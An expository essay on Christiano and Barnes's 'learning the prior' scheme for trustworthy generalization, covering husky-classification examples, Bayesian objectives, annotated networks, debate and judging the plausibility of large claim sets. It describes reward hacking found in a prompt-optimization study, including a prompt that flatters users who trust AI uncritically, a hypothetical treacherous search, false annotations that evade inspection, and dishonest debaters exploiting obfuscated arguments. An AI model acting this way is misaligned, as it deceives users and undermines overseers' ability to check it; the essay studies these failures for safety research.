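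This reply depends on people continuing to judge the candidates. But during the search, the network reads most of them in people's place, and a text might affect the network in a way unrelated to its meaning. People would notice such a text only when they tried to use it themselves.

### Does the problem return one step later?

A network still predicts the human answers at the end, and it has the same strange prior as any other network. A commenter asked Christiano whether this just moved the problem back a step. He replied that developers can draw as many IID samples from D* as they want, and that neural networks do well under those conditions. Another commenter said that people generalize from D to D*, so the network only has to generalize from a representative sample of D* to the rest of it.

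Suppose 30% of the huskies in D* are on grass, and people use the wolf guidebook to label a sample that includes 1,000 huskies. A network that relied on snow would get about 300 of them wrong, and training would push it towards another rule. On D, it would make no mistakes, so training would not push it away from that rule.

Some of the network's bias remains. As a third commenter pointed out, two networks with different architectures would give slightly different answers even after training on the same labels. But developers can use held-out labels to measure how often each network's answers differ from people's. They could not do this for a network trained directly on D if nobody knew how to label D*.

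As with counterfactual oversight, failures too rare to appear in the sample can survive. Christiano said that an image classifier trained this way would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to fool a network. The distribution of questions will also change after training. Christiano regards these as the ordinary problems of making a network robust, and he aimed to leave developers with no harder problems than these.

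The search for Z is harder to defend. A commenter who accepted that a network's implicit prior might be treacherous asked how anyone could use such a network to find a prior that wasn't. A treacherous search could produce a Z that looked harmless and gave good results until some crucial moment. Christiano did not answer this comment. The scheme's defence is that people judge Z before they rely on it, which helps only as far as they understand Z.

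Z can also reintroduce the original problem explicitly. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk research, Barnes described a Z that fits D perfectly by telling people to copy the output of a big neural network. Nobody would know whether to trust the answers on D*. Excluding such instructions requires giving them a low prior and having a more informative Z that scores higher.

### The Bayesian reading

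If Z is a single hypothesis about the world, the objective is Bayes' rule written in logarithms, and the Z with the highest score is the most probable hypothesis given D. Statisticians call this the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

Christiano describes Z as something richer, a full posterior, which is a probability distribution over hypotheses after seeing the data. In an epidemic forecast, for example, the number of people each patient infects might be equally likely under Z to be anywhere between 2 and 3. Prior(Z) then stands for a divergence, which measures how far the distribution in Z has moved from the person's prior.

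To see how this works, let p(h) be the prior probability of hypothesis h and q(h) the probability that Z gives it. For any q:

log p(D) = E_q[log p(D | h)] − KL(q ‖ p) + KL(q ‖ p(h | D))

E_q is an average over hypotheses weighted by q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier to compare a student model with its teacher. The left-hand side does not depend on q. The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals the exact posterior p(h | D). Choosing q to maximize

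E_q[log p(D | h)] − KL(q ‖ p)

therefore gives the exact posterior. This is the expected log likelihood minus the divergence from the prior. The appendix to Barnes's post prints the divergence with a plus sign, which would reward Z for moving away from the prior. Its claim that the scheme can reproduce an exact Bayesian update is correct with the minus sign.

Readers have disagreed about whether the scheme would yield a full posterior. Barnes said on AXRP that it is not meant to produce a MAP estimate. But the formula in Christiano's post has the form of a MAP objective, and he describes Z* as the set of assumptions, models and estimates that works best on past data, which sounds like a single best hypothesis.

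The labels can depend on whether labellers receive the single best hypothesis or the full posterior. Suppose the wolf description and the white-pixel rule are the only two hypotheses, and the rule fits better by 0.1 per photograph. A search for the single best hypothesis switches from the description to the rule at 150 photographs. Under the exact posterior, the wolf description has a probability of 73% after 140 photographs, 50% after 150 and 27% after 160. Labellers who received these probabilities would be unsure about a husky on grass, and their labels could reflect that uncertainty. Labellers who received only the winning guidebook would label the husky confidently, and after 150 photographs they would label it incorrectly.

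Another problem is that someone forecasting from an uncertain Z will naturally average the hypotheses' predictions and report one probability. The score for each known answer is then the logarithm of an average, but the identity requires the average of the logarithms.

The gap can be large. Suppose two equally plausible hypotheses give a coin a 90% and a 10% chance of landing heads, and ten tosses produce seven heads. The exact posterior puts 99.98% on the first hypothesis, which is odds of 6,561 to one. If people score each toss using the prediction averaged over both hypotheses, the best Z puts only about 72% on the first hypothesis, because that mixture predicts heads 67% of the time, which is closer to the observed 70% than the exact posterior's prediction. To reproduce the Bayesian update, people would have to assess the known answers separately under each hypothesis.

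### What it adds to amplification

On AXRP, Barnes gives an example of knowledge that rests on experience, like the programmer's hunch about code. Two debaters disagree about how to solve a physics problem. One says that conservation of energy works better in their experience, and the other says the same about calculating forces. Neither can prove it from first principles. They could argue about how each approach did on the first half of past problems, then on half of that half, and so on, but Barnes considers this impractical.

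Amplification alone has no good way to handle such a question. The overseer can have helpers go through the whole dataset again, which is very slow. Otherwise it has to leave the question unanswered or trust a model's answer it can't check. According to Barnes, imitative generalization instead goes through the data once and produces an object that captures what can be learned from it. The overseer then only has to look up what this object implies about energy and forces.

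Suppose the overseer has 100,000 questions that each depend on a million records. Rereading all the records for every question would take 100 billion readings. Testing 1,000 candidates for Z on every record would take a billion readings, and the overseer could then use the best candidate for every question. Networks would do most of the reading in both cases, but the search's advantage grows with the number of questions.

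A commenter asked Christiano why an amplified overseer couldn't consult D directly. He answered that the overseer would still need a method for learning from D, and that this method would have to do at least as well as ordinary machine learning without introducing new alignment problems. He wants the result to perform as well as a network trained directly on D, because if it only did better than unaided people, developers would still have a reason to use the network.

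A person with a few pages of notes would often forecast worse than someone who had practised on D for years. Christiano therefore proposes replacing the person with an amplified overseer, who could work with a Z far too large for anyone to read. This is somewhat harder than using amplification to answer questions, because the overseer must also judge well which background claims are plausible before seeing the evidence.

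Combining the two also makes the optimization harder. Fitting a network to D involves one search, whereas this scheme has to find Z* while learning how people would use many different Zs. In 2020, Christiano was fairly optimistic that researchers could solve such problems, but he thought it very possible that the approach would fail for more fundamental reasons.

### Attempts to run it

Barnes told AXRP in 2021 that nobody yet had a version of imitative generalization that seemed likely to work, only impractical versions that would roughly do the right thing. In June 2026, a commenter on *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph, 2026) still knew of no experiments on the scheme. The commenter also noted big similarities between it and the post's method, in which a system learns by rewriting plain-English instructions while the network's weights stay fixed.

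In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used GEPA, a 2025 method that uses two language models, an executor and an optimizer. The executor attempts a batch of tasks with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions. The optimizer reads the prompt, the attempts and the rewards, then writes a revised prompt. If the revision earns a higher reward on the same batch, GEPA tests it on separate validation tasks and adds it to a pool. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise from those that did best on at least one validation task, so that a single early success doesn't dominate the search. It finally returns the prompt with the highest average reward on the validation tasks.

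In GEPA, the prompt corresponds to Z, the executor to the labeller who uses Z, and the reward to the term for how well Z fits D. GEPA has no term corresponding to log Prior(Z). If it were used to identify huskies from the pictures in D, nothing in it would favor the wolf description over an equally successful rule about white pixels.

Biddulph and Carroll tested GEPA on three sets of tasks with deliberately flawed rewards:

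- In multiple-choice questions, half the questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward went to answers that followed the hint.
- In conversations about delusional ideas, the reward favoured agreeing with users who had trusted AI uncritically before and giving sensible answers to sceptical users.
- In a word puzzle, the model had to criticize its own solution, but an automated grader read the criticism and could mark the solution down for it.

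The resulting prompts often described the exploit explicitly. One contained instructions for the executor to check how the user had treated earlier advice, then confirm the suspicions of users who had acted on that advice without review and debunk those of users who had consulted professionals. Biddulph and Carroll compared these prompts with the written reasoning of models that had learned the same tasks by reinforcement learning. Among systems that exploited the reward often, the prompts revealed the exploit more consistently than the written reasoning did. The researchers chose exploits simple enough for a model to carry out without written reasoning, so the result may not extend to complicated ones.

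They could also edit what the system had learned by having another language model delete the parts of each prompt that described the exploit. Exploitation then fell, and performance on the intended task rose. This is some evidence for an assumption behind learning the prior, that text can carry useful lessons that people can inspect and correct. But in the main experiments, the editing model was told which exploit to remove. A human prior would have to give a bad instruction a lower score during the search, before anyone had identified the problem.

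The optimizer models did have something like a prior of their own, in that they seemed reluctant to suggest exploits. Biddulph and Carroll attribute this reluctance to alignment training and, because they wanted to find exploits, told the models in most runs to look for them. An experiment on learning the prior would instead keep a preference for sensible instructions, get it from people, and make it an explicit part of the score.

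The executor was a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rather than a person or a model trained to imitate one. A prompt can work on such a model even if its effect differs from what a human reader would expect. In a few cases, an edited prompt still led indirectly to some exploitation after the main description of the exploit was gone. Methods that search over individual tokens can find effective prompts that look like random text. The tests used new tasks of the same three kinds, so they don't show whether the lessons in a prompt would carry over from D to a different D*.

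Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the executor as optimizing text did, but in two of the three settings it earned more reward than any prompt. Showing the optimizer answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning helped in some settings, and in effect put part of what that model had learned into words. The remaining gap matters for Christiano's goal of matching ordinary training, because some of what a network learns may not fit into a prompt of manageable length.

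If a language model, instead of people, judged how plausible each guidebook is, it would bring its own inductive biases into the search. Learning the prior was meant to avoid this. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, by Bazigaran and Sohn, gives evidence that these biases differ from people's. It compares people and language models on the number game, in which a player sees a few numbers that fit a hidden concept and judges which others belong. People moved flexibly between using rules, such as "powers of two", and using similarity to the numbers they had seen, while the models relied more on mathematical rules. People could also generalize from a single example, whereas the models needed more.

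## How the background material could be represented and used

Learning the prior can compete with ordinary training only if people using Z answer new questions about as well as a network trained directly on D. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes treats choosing how to represent Z as a core difficulty. Z has to be able to hold everything a network could learn from D, and it has to be something that a search can find and people can understand.

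Christiano and Barnes have considered representing the background material as a short text, a library too long to read, or a neural network with notes on its parts. The dog-breed task, in which every husky in D stands on snow and some in D* stand on grass, shows the weaknesses of each.

### A few pages of text

The wolf description is enough to identify a husky on grass, but similar breeds are harder to tell apart. A guidebook with 3,000 words for 120 breeds has 25 words per breed, which may not be enough to distinguish a husky from a malamute, another large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

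More pages would help only up to a point. Barnes notes that explaining breeds in words is probably much harder than teaching them by example, and that people who look for listed features may do worse than people who recognise a breed without thinking about it. A diagram of each breed's main features would help, but only because people are already very good at seeing. It is much less clear how to help someone follow instructions about protein folding.

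Text is also hard to search. When a network makes a mistake, its gradient can be used to work out how to adjust each weight, but there is no gradient for replacing "fluffy" with "woolly" or rewriting a chapter. Barnes and Christiano both suggest having people write candidate guidebooks and training a model to imitate the writers. One could then search that model's latent space, the numerical codes from which it generates text, where small steps are possible. Christiano's version assumes that imitating the writers is easy compared with the rest of the training, and that searching these codes is easier than searching a network's weights. He thought both assumptions quite plausible but had no experiments to support them.

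### A library consulted through helpers

Christiano gets around the limit on pages by letting Z be as large as a library and having the labeller consult it through amplification or debate. In a debate, two models argue over what to predict about a picture, assuming that everything in the library is true. For the husky on grass, one model might cite a passage on wolf-like breeds and suggest a malamute. The other might cite a claim in the library that malamutes never have blue eyes. The labeller then looks at the dog's eyes and can ignore nearly all the rest of the library.

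Nobody could write out a library of trillions of words, so another model, M_Z, would represent it by returning the i-th word when given the number i. Christiano doubts that one long string of words would work even when represented this way. He prefers a tree in which each complicated description leads to slightly simpler ones, until the branches end in something a person can read. M_Z then has to unpack only one step at a time. The search would choose a compact code from which M_Z generates the whole tree.

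The labeller's conclusions are then only as good as the debate or amplification behind them. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when people debated physics questions before human judges, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a few wrong steps that neither debater could identify. If one step in 10,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it, and so could rarely tell the argument from an honest one of the same length.

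They conclude that debate may be able to verify only arguments that are small compared with the computation used in training, or that stay correct unless many steps fail. They believe the same limit may apply to amplification. Looking up the eye colour of malamutes would be safe, but a prediction that depended on thousands of passages at once might not be.

Barnes and Christiano suggest learning the prior as a possible way to trust what models learn from data when no such argument is available. But if Z is a library that people can use only through debate, the scheme has the same limit it was meant to avoid.

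### Whether the helpers bring the shift back

In the comments on "Learning the prior", jon_crescent raised a different objection to a large Z. The scheme is supposed to avoid running a network on inputs unlike those it was trained on, but the helpers that look things up in Z are networks too. If they were trained on D and then assist the labeller on D*, the scheme seems to face distribution shift again.

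Suppose a helper picks the pages a labeller should read for each photograph. In D, it learns to fetch the pages on Arctic breeds whenever it sees snow. For the husky on grass, it fetches the pages on herding dogs, and the labeller, who has read nothing about huskies, answers "German shepherd". The final model trains on that label. Z* may be perfect, and the final model's task is still IID, but the answer is wrong because of a distribution shift in the helper's task of choosing pages from Z*.

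Christiano's reply was to use separate helpers for D and D* or to train the same ones on both. Neither option requires knowing the right answers for D*, because people can look at photographs of dogs on grass and mark which pages are relevant. The helper then trains on these photographs, so its training doesn't reward relying on snow.

The commenter, jon_crescent, accepted this but questioned whether Z would still be needed. Training helpers properly on D* could mean running iterated amplification there from the beginning, starting with unaided people. An overseer whose helpers can search an enormous library could then have them search D itself. If Z isn't much smaller than D, jon_crescent saw no obvious major advantage to either route.

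The commenter found Christiano's answer, that the overseer would still need a good and safe method for learning from D, "compelling, though not decisive".

Training the helpers on both sets removes the shift in their inputs, provided people can label the helpers' questions about D*. Whether the overseer should consult Z or D depends on how much smaller Z can be than D.

The model that holds the library could cause a similar problem if some page never comes up for any photograph in D but determines the answers in D*. Christiano suggested that the process for judging Z's plausibility would deal with this. Training would reward Z's scoring model for pointing out any page that D doesn't need, since such a page makes Z needlessly complicated. Every page would therefore come up in training somewhere in the huge implicit tree of questions. By then, he was less optimistic about compressing so large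 an object into a model.

### A Z about as small as a network

The commenter's "distilled core assumption" is that a much smaller Z can hold the important information in D. For example, if D recorded the movements of the planets, Z might be the laws of physics. A small Z would settle whether to consult D, because consulting Z would take much less work.

Christiano thinks the assumption is right. The weights of a network trained on D are already a condensed version of D, and Z only has to compete with that network. He therefore expects Z* to be roughly the size of the network's weights.

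Suppose D contains 1.2 million photographs of 150,000 numbers each, and a network with 25 million weights learns to classify them. The photographs contain 180 billion numbers in total, about 7,000 times the number of weights. The weights would still fill far more than a few pages. Someone reading one weight per second for eight hours a day would need about 870 days to finish.

When Christiano wrote "Learning the prior", he imagined a Z much bigger than a network, which a network would somehow condense. He later moved away from this, partly for reasons given in another post, which the commenter took to be the problem of obfuscated arguments. He came to think that Z would have to reflect the structure of the ordinary network, rather than be the output of a second model that states everything the first has learned. He assumes for now that people have plenty of time to study Z. If the scheme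 works under that assumption, he expects extending it to people with limited time to be straightforward.

His main reservation is that finding such a Z "seems really hard" and may only restate the original problem. The size argument shows that the lessons of D fit in a compact object, the weights, but not that they fit in one people can also read.

### A network with notes on its parts

If Z has to resemble a network, it could simply be one, with annotations that say what its parts compute. In Barnes's example, one note might say that neuron 327 indicates dog ears and another that the final neuron indicates a husky. A labeller who assumes the notes are true can run the network on a new picture and read off the answer. The search adjusts the weights and the notes together to maximize:

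log Prior(weights, notes) + Σ log P(y | x, weights, notes), summed over all (x, y) in D

An advantage of this form is that some parts can remain unexplained. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the pictures. A written Z would have to explain the calculation to this person pixel by pixel, starting with how to find edges. With annotated parts that detect floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats, the person could do the task without knowing how the detectors work. The search is also easier than searching over text alone, because it can start from a network that has already trained on D and contains useful features of dogs.

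But a note can be false. Suppose part of the network responds to snow but is described in its note as a husky detector. It responds to every husky in D, so labellers who trust the note give the right answers and the data term is as high as possible. The table compares this network with two others.

| What the part responds to | Its note | Fit to D | Answer for a husky on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
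| Ears, coat and face | "Husky detector" | Perfect | Husky |
| Snow | "Snow detector, which means husky" | Perfect | Not a husky |
| Snow | "Husky detector" | Perfect | Not a husky |

Only the prior can separate them. People would reject the honest note about snow for the same reason they would reject the white-pixel rule. To reject the false note, they have to compare it with the weights. They might see that the supposed husky detector receives a strong signal from a part that measures whiteness in the lower half of the picture and nothing from the parts for ears, tail or coat, which would be unlikely in a real husky detector.

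The search could get around this check by also giving the whiteness part a false note, such as "fluffy coat". People would then have to look at what feeds into that part, and so on down to the pixels, where they can see directly what the weights do. A false note goes undetected only if the notes beneath it are false in a matching way, or if nobody looks far enough. People could check every connection in a small network, but in a large one they would need help, and would again face the question of how far to trust the helpers.

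Good notes could also let labellers correct the network. If the parts for a fluffy coat, pointed ears and a tail all respond to the picture on grass but the final neuron doesn't, a labeller might still answer "husky". Barnes acknowledges that nobody knows what notes would let people use everything a network has learned, or understand it well enough to judge its plausibility. The network might have no parts for ears and coats, and might instead predict breeds from quantities people have no words for. Finding out what those quantities imply about dogs would be the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) again.

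### Microscope AI

Barnes compares the annotated network with Microscope AI, an idea from Chris Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. Developers would train a network to predict some data, study what it had learned, and use those insights to make decisions, without letting the network act. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which Hubinger wrote after long exchanges with Olah, uses Google Translate as an example. An ordinary user gets translations from it, while a microscope would give access to everything the system has implicitly learned about language.

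Microscope AI trains the network first and then looks for an understandable version of it, whereas learning the prior searches among understandable versions from the start. If snow is enough to identify huskies in D, ordinary training may produce a network that detects snow well but has learned nothing specific to huskies. Developers could find this shortcut by inspecting the network and remove it, but the network might contain no better rule for them to read. In learning the prior, people's preference for ears and coats affects the search, so the search can favour a network that uses those features even though snow fits D equally well.

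An advantage of microscope AI is that its first step is ordinary training, which developers already know how to do. In his 2020 overview, Hubinger considers that step likely to be competitive but leaves open how many resources it would take to extract what the network has learned. He also wants developers to check that the network only models the data and isn't optimizing for something. That distinction may be hard to draw, since a model that can answer "What is the best action for this agent?" probably has to do some optimization.

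Hubinger expects Microscope AI to suit a small number of important decisions, where the stakes justify paying a person to study the evidence, but not large numbers of routine ones. Learning the prior avoids this limit because people label only a sample of D* and a network then learns to imitate their labels.

Both approaches work only if what the network knows can be put in a form people understand. Barnes gives a somewhat encouraging example from the dog task. The team that built OpenAI's Microscope, a collection of images showing what the neurons of several vision networks respond to, learned a lot from it about identifying dog breeds. So people can learn from a network, but it is unclear whether they could learn enough to match it.

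Olah is more optimistic than many AI safety researchers about how much of a network people could eventually read. He compares the result to computer code that might be as long as the Linux kernel but would still be understandable and faithful to the network. He also expects networks to become clearer for a while as they grow, because they gain the capacity to represent concepts properly. Somewhere beyond human level, he expects them to become harder to read as their concepts become alien. If he is right, the method would work less well on the most capable networks, where people need it most. Hubinger thinks an amplified overseer might be able to keep understanding networks for longer as they become more capable.

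### What people can read in a network so far

Most methods that turn a network's internal states into words describe one activation at a time, meaning the numbers a layer produces for a particular input. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) includes the logit lens, which applies a language model's final output step to an earlier layer. This shows which words already score highly at that layer, such as "cat" before the last layer has produced it.

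Natural language autoencoders give fuller descriptions. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), one model describes an activation in words and a second reconstructs the activation from the description. Both start as copies of the model under study and are trained with reinforcement learning to make the reconstruction close to the original activation. Researchers can read the descriptions, which can include concepts they hadn't thought to look for. But the descriptions contain demonstrably false claims about the text the studied model was reading, at a rate that doesn't fall with training.

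This is close to the problem of the false husky note. The description only has to help a network reconstruct the activation, and a sentence can do that even if it is false as a person would read it. In learning the prior, people's own answers set the standard for how to read Z, and people compare the notes with the weights. Autoencoder training has neither safeguard. *From Correlation to Cause* recommends sorting the claims by reliability, which would also help labellers decide which notes to trust.

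Researchers have also trained activation oracles, models that answer questions about another model's activations. In March 2026, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda published a post entitled "Current activation oracles are hard to use", which *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) cites. Being able to read a fact from a model's activations also doesn't guarantee being able to act on it. According to the title of a 2026 paper cited in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026), mechanistic methods "cannot correct language model errors despite near-perfect internal representations". This is only indirectly bad news for learning the prior, which doesn't require anyone to repair the network. People could in principle read the right answer from the representation and label the question themselves.

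The recognition test described earlier often picked out the answer a model knew, but researchers had to supply the question and the candidate answers. Z has to contain lessons that nobody knew to ask about and state them for the whole network instead of for one input. None of these methods produces notes that people could check against all of a network's weights and then use to predict as well as the network does.

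### Keeping up with ordinary training

Even if a good Z exists, finding it may take too much work. Ordinary training adjusts one set of weights to fit D. A search for an annotated network has to adjust the notes as well, and each change to the weights can make a true note false, so people or models trained on their judgments have to keep checking the notes. Starting from a network already trained on D saves work, but that network may contain the snow detector, which the search would then have to remove even though it fits the data perfectly.

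Some skills may also never be put into words. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can justifiably be 90% confident about far more things than they could prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. Biddulph and Carroll's prompts did worse than reinforcement learning in most settings, which is consistent with this, though longer instructions or a better search might narrow the gap.

An annotated network can keep this kind of skill by leaving parts unexplained, but those parts were trained on D and must now work on D*. A detector for fluffy coats trained only on coats against snow may fail on coats against grass. Sighted labellers could see the coat for themselves, notice the mistake and ignore the detector. The blind labeller couldn't notice it, and neither could anyone using a part annotated "this protein folds stably" on a kind of protein that nobody has tested. Leaving more of the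 network unexplained may help it match ordinary training, but it also makes people's answers depend more on the network generalizing from D to D* by itself.

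## Judging whether a large body of claims is plausible

A person labeling one photograph needs only the few passages of Z about dogs like the one pictured, but people scoring Z during the search have to judge how probable all of it is before seeing any of D. If Z is a library, or a network with thousands of notes, nobody can consider all of it at once, so the score has to come from judgments on small pieces.

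### When every statement has to be true

Christiano describes the prior as the probability that the background material is true. Read literally, this means the probability that every statement in Z is true. Suppose Z contains 1,000 statements, each 99% likely, and the truth of one has no bearing on the others. Then:

P(all true) = 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

A careful reference book would score about this badly, while a pamphlet with ten such statements would score 90%. A single statement that is certainly false, such as a misprint that makes a husky heavier than an elephant, would reduce the book's score to zero, although the book would still be almost as useful.

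In *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), Geoffrey Irving suggests attaching a probability to each statement, so that Z can include uncertain claims without depending entirely on their being true. People would also need to ask what terms such as "fluffy" mean. But they would still have to combine their judgments into one number for the whole of Z.

If each of 1,000 statements has a 99% probability of being true, the probability that all of them are true depends on how they are related. If they all rephrase one claim, they are true or false together, and the probability is 99%. If they can't all be true together, the probability is zero. Judging each statement separately can't distinguish these cases.

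### From huskies to tomatoes

Irving, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, wrote most of *Learning the smooth prior* in January 2021, and the published version adds an exchange with Rohin Shah and comments by Hubinger. Its main example is a series of sentences that begins by describing a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. The second sentence replaces "looks like" with "very similar to", and the third replaces "large" with "big". Further small changes lead to "Tomatoes are usually red".

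If each sentence is 90% likely to be true, any few of the husky sentences are about 90% likely to all be true, because they make nearly the same claim. Adding the tomato sentence lowers this to about 81% (0.9 × 0.9), since tomatoes have little to do with huskies.

Because of the gradual series, we can't sort all the sentences into independent groups, judge each group once and multiply the results. Wherever we drew a boundary in the series, the sentences on either side would nearly always be true or false together. We also can't assume that each sentence depends on only a few neighbours, because smaller steps would produce more neighbours.

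*Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later commentary, points out that researchers have generated series like this by moving gradually between a language model's internal codes for two sentences. The sentences in between were almost always grammatical, but one series went straight from "i can't do it" to "i can do it". A Z that contained both as plain statements would have a probability of zero.

Even when sentences depend on each other in a simple way, small errors in judging their probabilities can greatly change the probability that all of them are true. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences, the first is 90% likely, and each later one depends only on the one before it. If each later sentence is 99.9% likely given that the previous one is true, the probability that all of them are true is 33%. If each is 99% likely instead, it is 0.004%. Few people could confidently say which of the two figures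 is right for a pair of sentences about huskies.

Irving hopes that something like an "n-way assumption" holds, under which the probability of Z follows from the probabilities of all groups of n statements, for some small n. Pairs are enough in the series just described, and also for quantities with a joint normal distribution, whose averages and pairwise correlations determine everything else. Irving doesn't say how to do the calculation for ordinary statements, and calls the idea vague.

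### Why judging pairs is not enough

In an example with two fair coin tosses, the first claim is that coin one shows heads, and the second is that coin two does. The table gives three possibilities for a third claim.

| Third claim | Probability of each claim | Probability of each pair | Probability of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of the two coins shows heads | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| A separate third coin shows heads | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
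| The two coins match | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Someone who judged every claim and every pair perfectly could not tell these cases apart. (*Notes on Learning the Prior* gives a similar example with a four-sided die, but there the single claims have different probabilities, so a judge could distinguish the cases by asking about each claim alone.)

Judging larger groups of claims doesn't remove the problem. Suppose ten claims are that each of ten coins landed heads, and an eleventh is about whether the number of heads is odd or even. Any ten of the eleven claims look independent. But if the eleventh is that the number of heads is odd, the eleven can't all be true, because ten is even.

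The same thing can happen with statements that are individually very likely. Suppose that among 1,000 statements, the number of false ones is 0 with probability 9%, 10 with probability 1%, and 11 with probability 90%, and that the false ones are chosen at random. Each statement is then 99% likely to be true and each pair 98.01% likely, as if the statements were independent. But the probability that all are true is 9%, about 2,000 times what it would be if they were independent. If the number of false statements were instead 6, 10 or 14, with suitable probabilities, each statement and each pair would be as likely as before, but the probability that all are true would be zero.

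Statements are k-wise independent if every group of k is independent. Berend (2024), in *Exact expressions for the maximal probability that all k-wise independent bits are 1*, describes finding the highest possible probability that all such statements are true as a long-standing question. For the 1,000 statements, with k = 2, this maximum is the 9% just given. *The Maximal Probability that k-wise Independent Bits are All 1* (2008) gives a formula that relates the maximum for each odd k to the maximum for k − 1. The formula implies that checking every group of three as well would lower the maximum only to about 8.9%.

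### What a dishonest debater could exploit

One way to score a large body of claims Z is to let two models debate its probability. In Shah's example, one debater gives Z a probability of 10⁻³⁰, by multiplying 10⁻¹³ for the first half by 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The other agrees about the first half but gives the second 10⁻¹¹, for a total of 10⁻²⁴. They keep splitting the part they disagree about until they reach a single sentence, such as "a husky is a type of dog", and a person decides how likely it is given the rest of Z.

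Irving's objection concerns this last step. The person can't read the rest of Z, so the debate works only if a few other statements are enough to settle the question. In the coin example, a dishonest debater could defend three incompatible claims by showing that each pair is consistent. An honest opponent could answer by citing all three at once. If the conflict appeared only when 1,000 claims were taken together, there might be no answer short enough for a person to follow.

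A debater could also make a good Z look improbable. Four of the husky sentences are each about 90% likely to be true, and the chance that all four are true is also about 90%, but someone who treated them as independent would calculate 0.9⁴, or 66%. Irving compares choosing statements that only seem independent to "lying with statistics".

Shah replied that the rest of Z is just a large source that debaters can quote, as in any debate. He asked whether, if that makes judging Z impossible, it should also make ordinary debates impossible. Irving answered that people may be able to check debates about some questions but not others. He had tried to think of a form of debate about the probability of Z that people could judge, but couldn't find one. He took this as evidence that finding one might at least require work.

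Another trick is to give mutually exclusive possibilities probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Suppose Z covers 100 rival explanations of some data, and a debater claims in each of 100 separate debates that a different explanation has a 5% probability. Each claim may sound modest, but the probabilities add up to 500%. Irving calls this "lie via normalization". To catch it, a scheme for learning the prior would have to sample possibilities from across Z, estimate the total probability and push it down if it was too high.

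Hubinger suggests letting a debater cite what its opponent would have said about another question before the current debate began. In an example Irving takes from the economist Tyler Cowen, a model supports government stimulus in one conversation on the grounds that supply responds strongly to prices, then supports higher minimum wages in another on the grounds that it doesn't. Quoting one answer against the other exposes the contradiction. Hubinger acknowledges that this fails if an inconsistency is spread over too many answers to show to a person.

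### What a useful theorem would have to prove

Shah expects that if an assumption is only approximately true, a sufficiently capable system will eventually find an argument that exploits the inaccuracy. He sees three possible solutions: block such arguments or show that they don't exist, show that a slightly wrong prior does no harm, or consider larger groups of statements as models become more capable.

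Irving leans towards a softer version of the first. He compares it to computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. If a calculation is proven stable, no choice of inputs, however clever, can make the rounding errors exceed a known limit. A theorem about Z could similarly limit how far a score based on small groups can be from the truth, so developers would know how large a safety margin to leave. Without such a limit, the system would have to report uncertainty instead of giving a score.

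The results on k-wise independence have roughly this form but are far from sufficient. They concern statements that look exactly independent in small groups, whereas statements about huskies overlap heavily, and people's judgments contain errors. The results also limit the probability of the 1,000 statements only from above. The highest possible log probability is 7.6 above the value for independent statements, about half the advantage that people gave the wolf description over the white-pixel rule. The lowest possible probability is zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so no finite margin would be enough.

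*Notes on Learning the Prior* proposes classifying the patterns of dependence that make judgments about small groups of claims misleading. Developers could then try to exclude those patterns from Z, or prove that any argument relying on one has a much simpler counterargument.

### Are people's priors good enough?

A commenter on Barnes's post raised the more basic objection that people are bad at assigning priors even to fairly simple statements, and that this is the main reason they need science.

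Barnes replied that science mostly works by collecting data and seeing how well theories fit them. Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, so scientists still need a prior that favours simple and elegant ones. But they can also design an experiment for which two theories predict different results. The search for Z has no such test if nobody can label D*, so when two hypotheses fit D equally well, as in the dog example, nothing would correct a mistaken prior.

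Barnes also argued that no available prior is better than the best one an amplified human can give. If amplified humans think the network's prior is better, they can use it, so in theory the scheme should never do worse than ordinary training. This holds only if they can tell when to defer. They would have to accept the network's judgment where it reflected a real pattern in protein folding, say, and reject it where it relied on white pixels rather than on what a wolf looks like. If they could reliably recognise the difference, much of the original problem would already be solved. If they deferred whenever they felt unsure, the network's prior would determine the answers to the hardest questions, as in ordinary training.

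The commenter also worried that parts of Z may interact in arbitrarily complicated ways, so that nobody could calculate its prior piece by piece. Barnes answered that amplification would help and that people only have to compare versions of Z, but wasn't sure how much of an obstacle the problem would be in practice.

Comparison does make the task easier. Suppose two versions of Z differ only in whether they contain statement s or statement s′, and call everything else R. Then:

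P(R and s) / P(R and s′) = P(s | R) / P(s′ | R)

The probability of R cancels, so nobody has to know whether it is 10⁻²⁴ or 10⁻³⁰. But people still have to judge s and s′ given everything relevant in R. Suppose R contains two claims, that the first coin shows heads and that the second coin shows heads, while s is "exactly one coin shows heads" and s′ is "the coins match". s and s′ seem equally plausible given either claim alone, but given both claims, s is impossible and s′ is certain.

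Comparisons also let small biases compound. If people overrated each of 1,000 successive edits by 1%, they would overestimate the final version's probability relative to the first by a factor of about 21,000. Developers could test for this with a chain of edits that ends with the original text. Consistent ratios around such a loop multiply to exactly one, so any other result would reveal an error. However, developers would have to try many loops, and consistent judgments can still be wrong.

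### Debates that don't require finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial answer to the problem of dependent claims. It describes a debate in which one side can win without locating the mistake in the other's argument. Alice breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob assigns probabilities to them. Alice then chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim until a human settles the last question.

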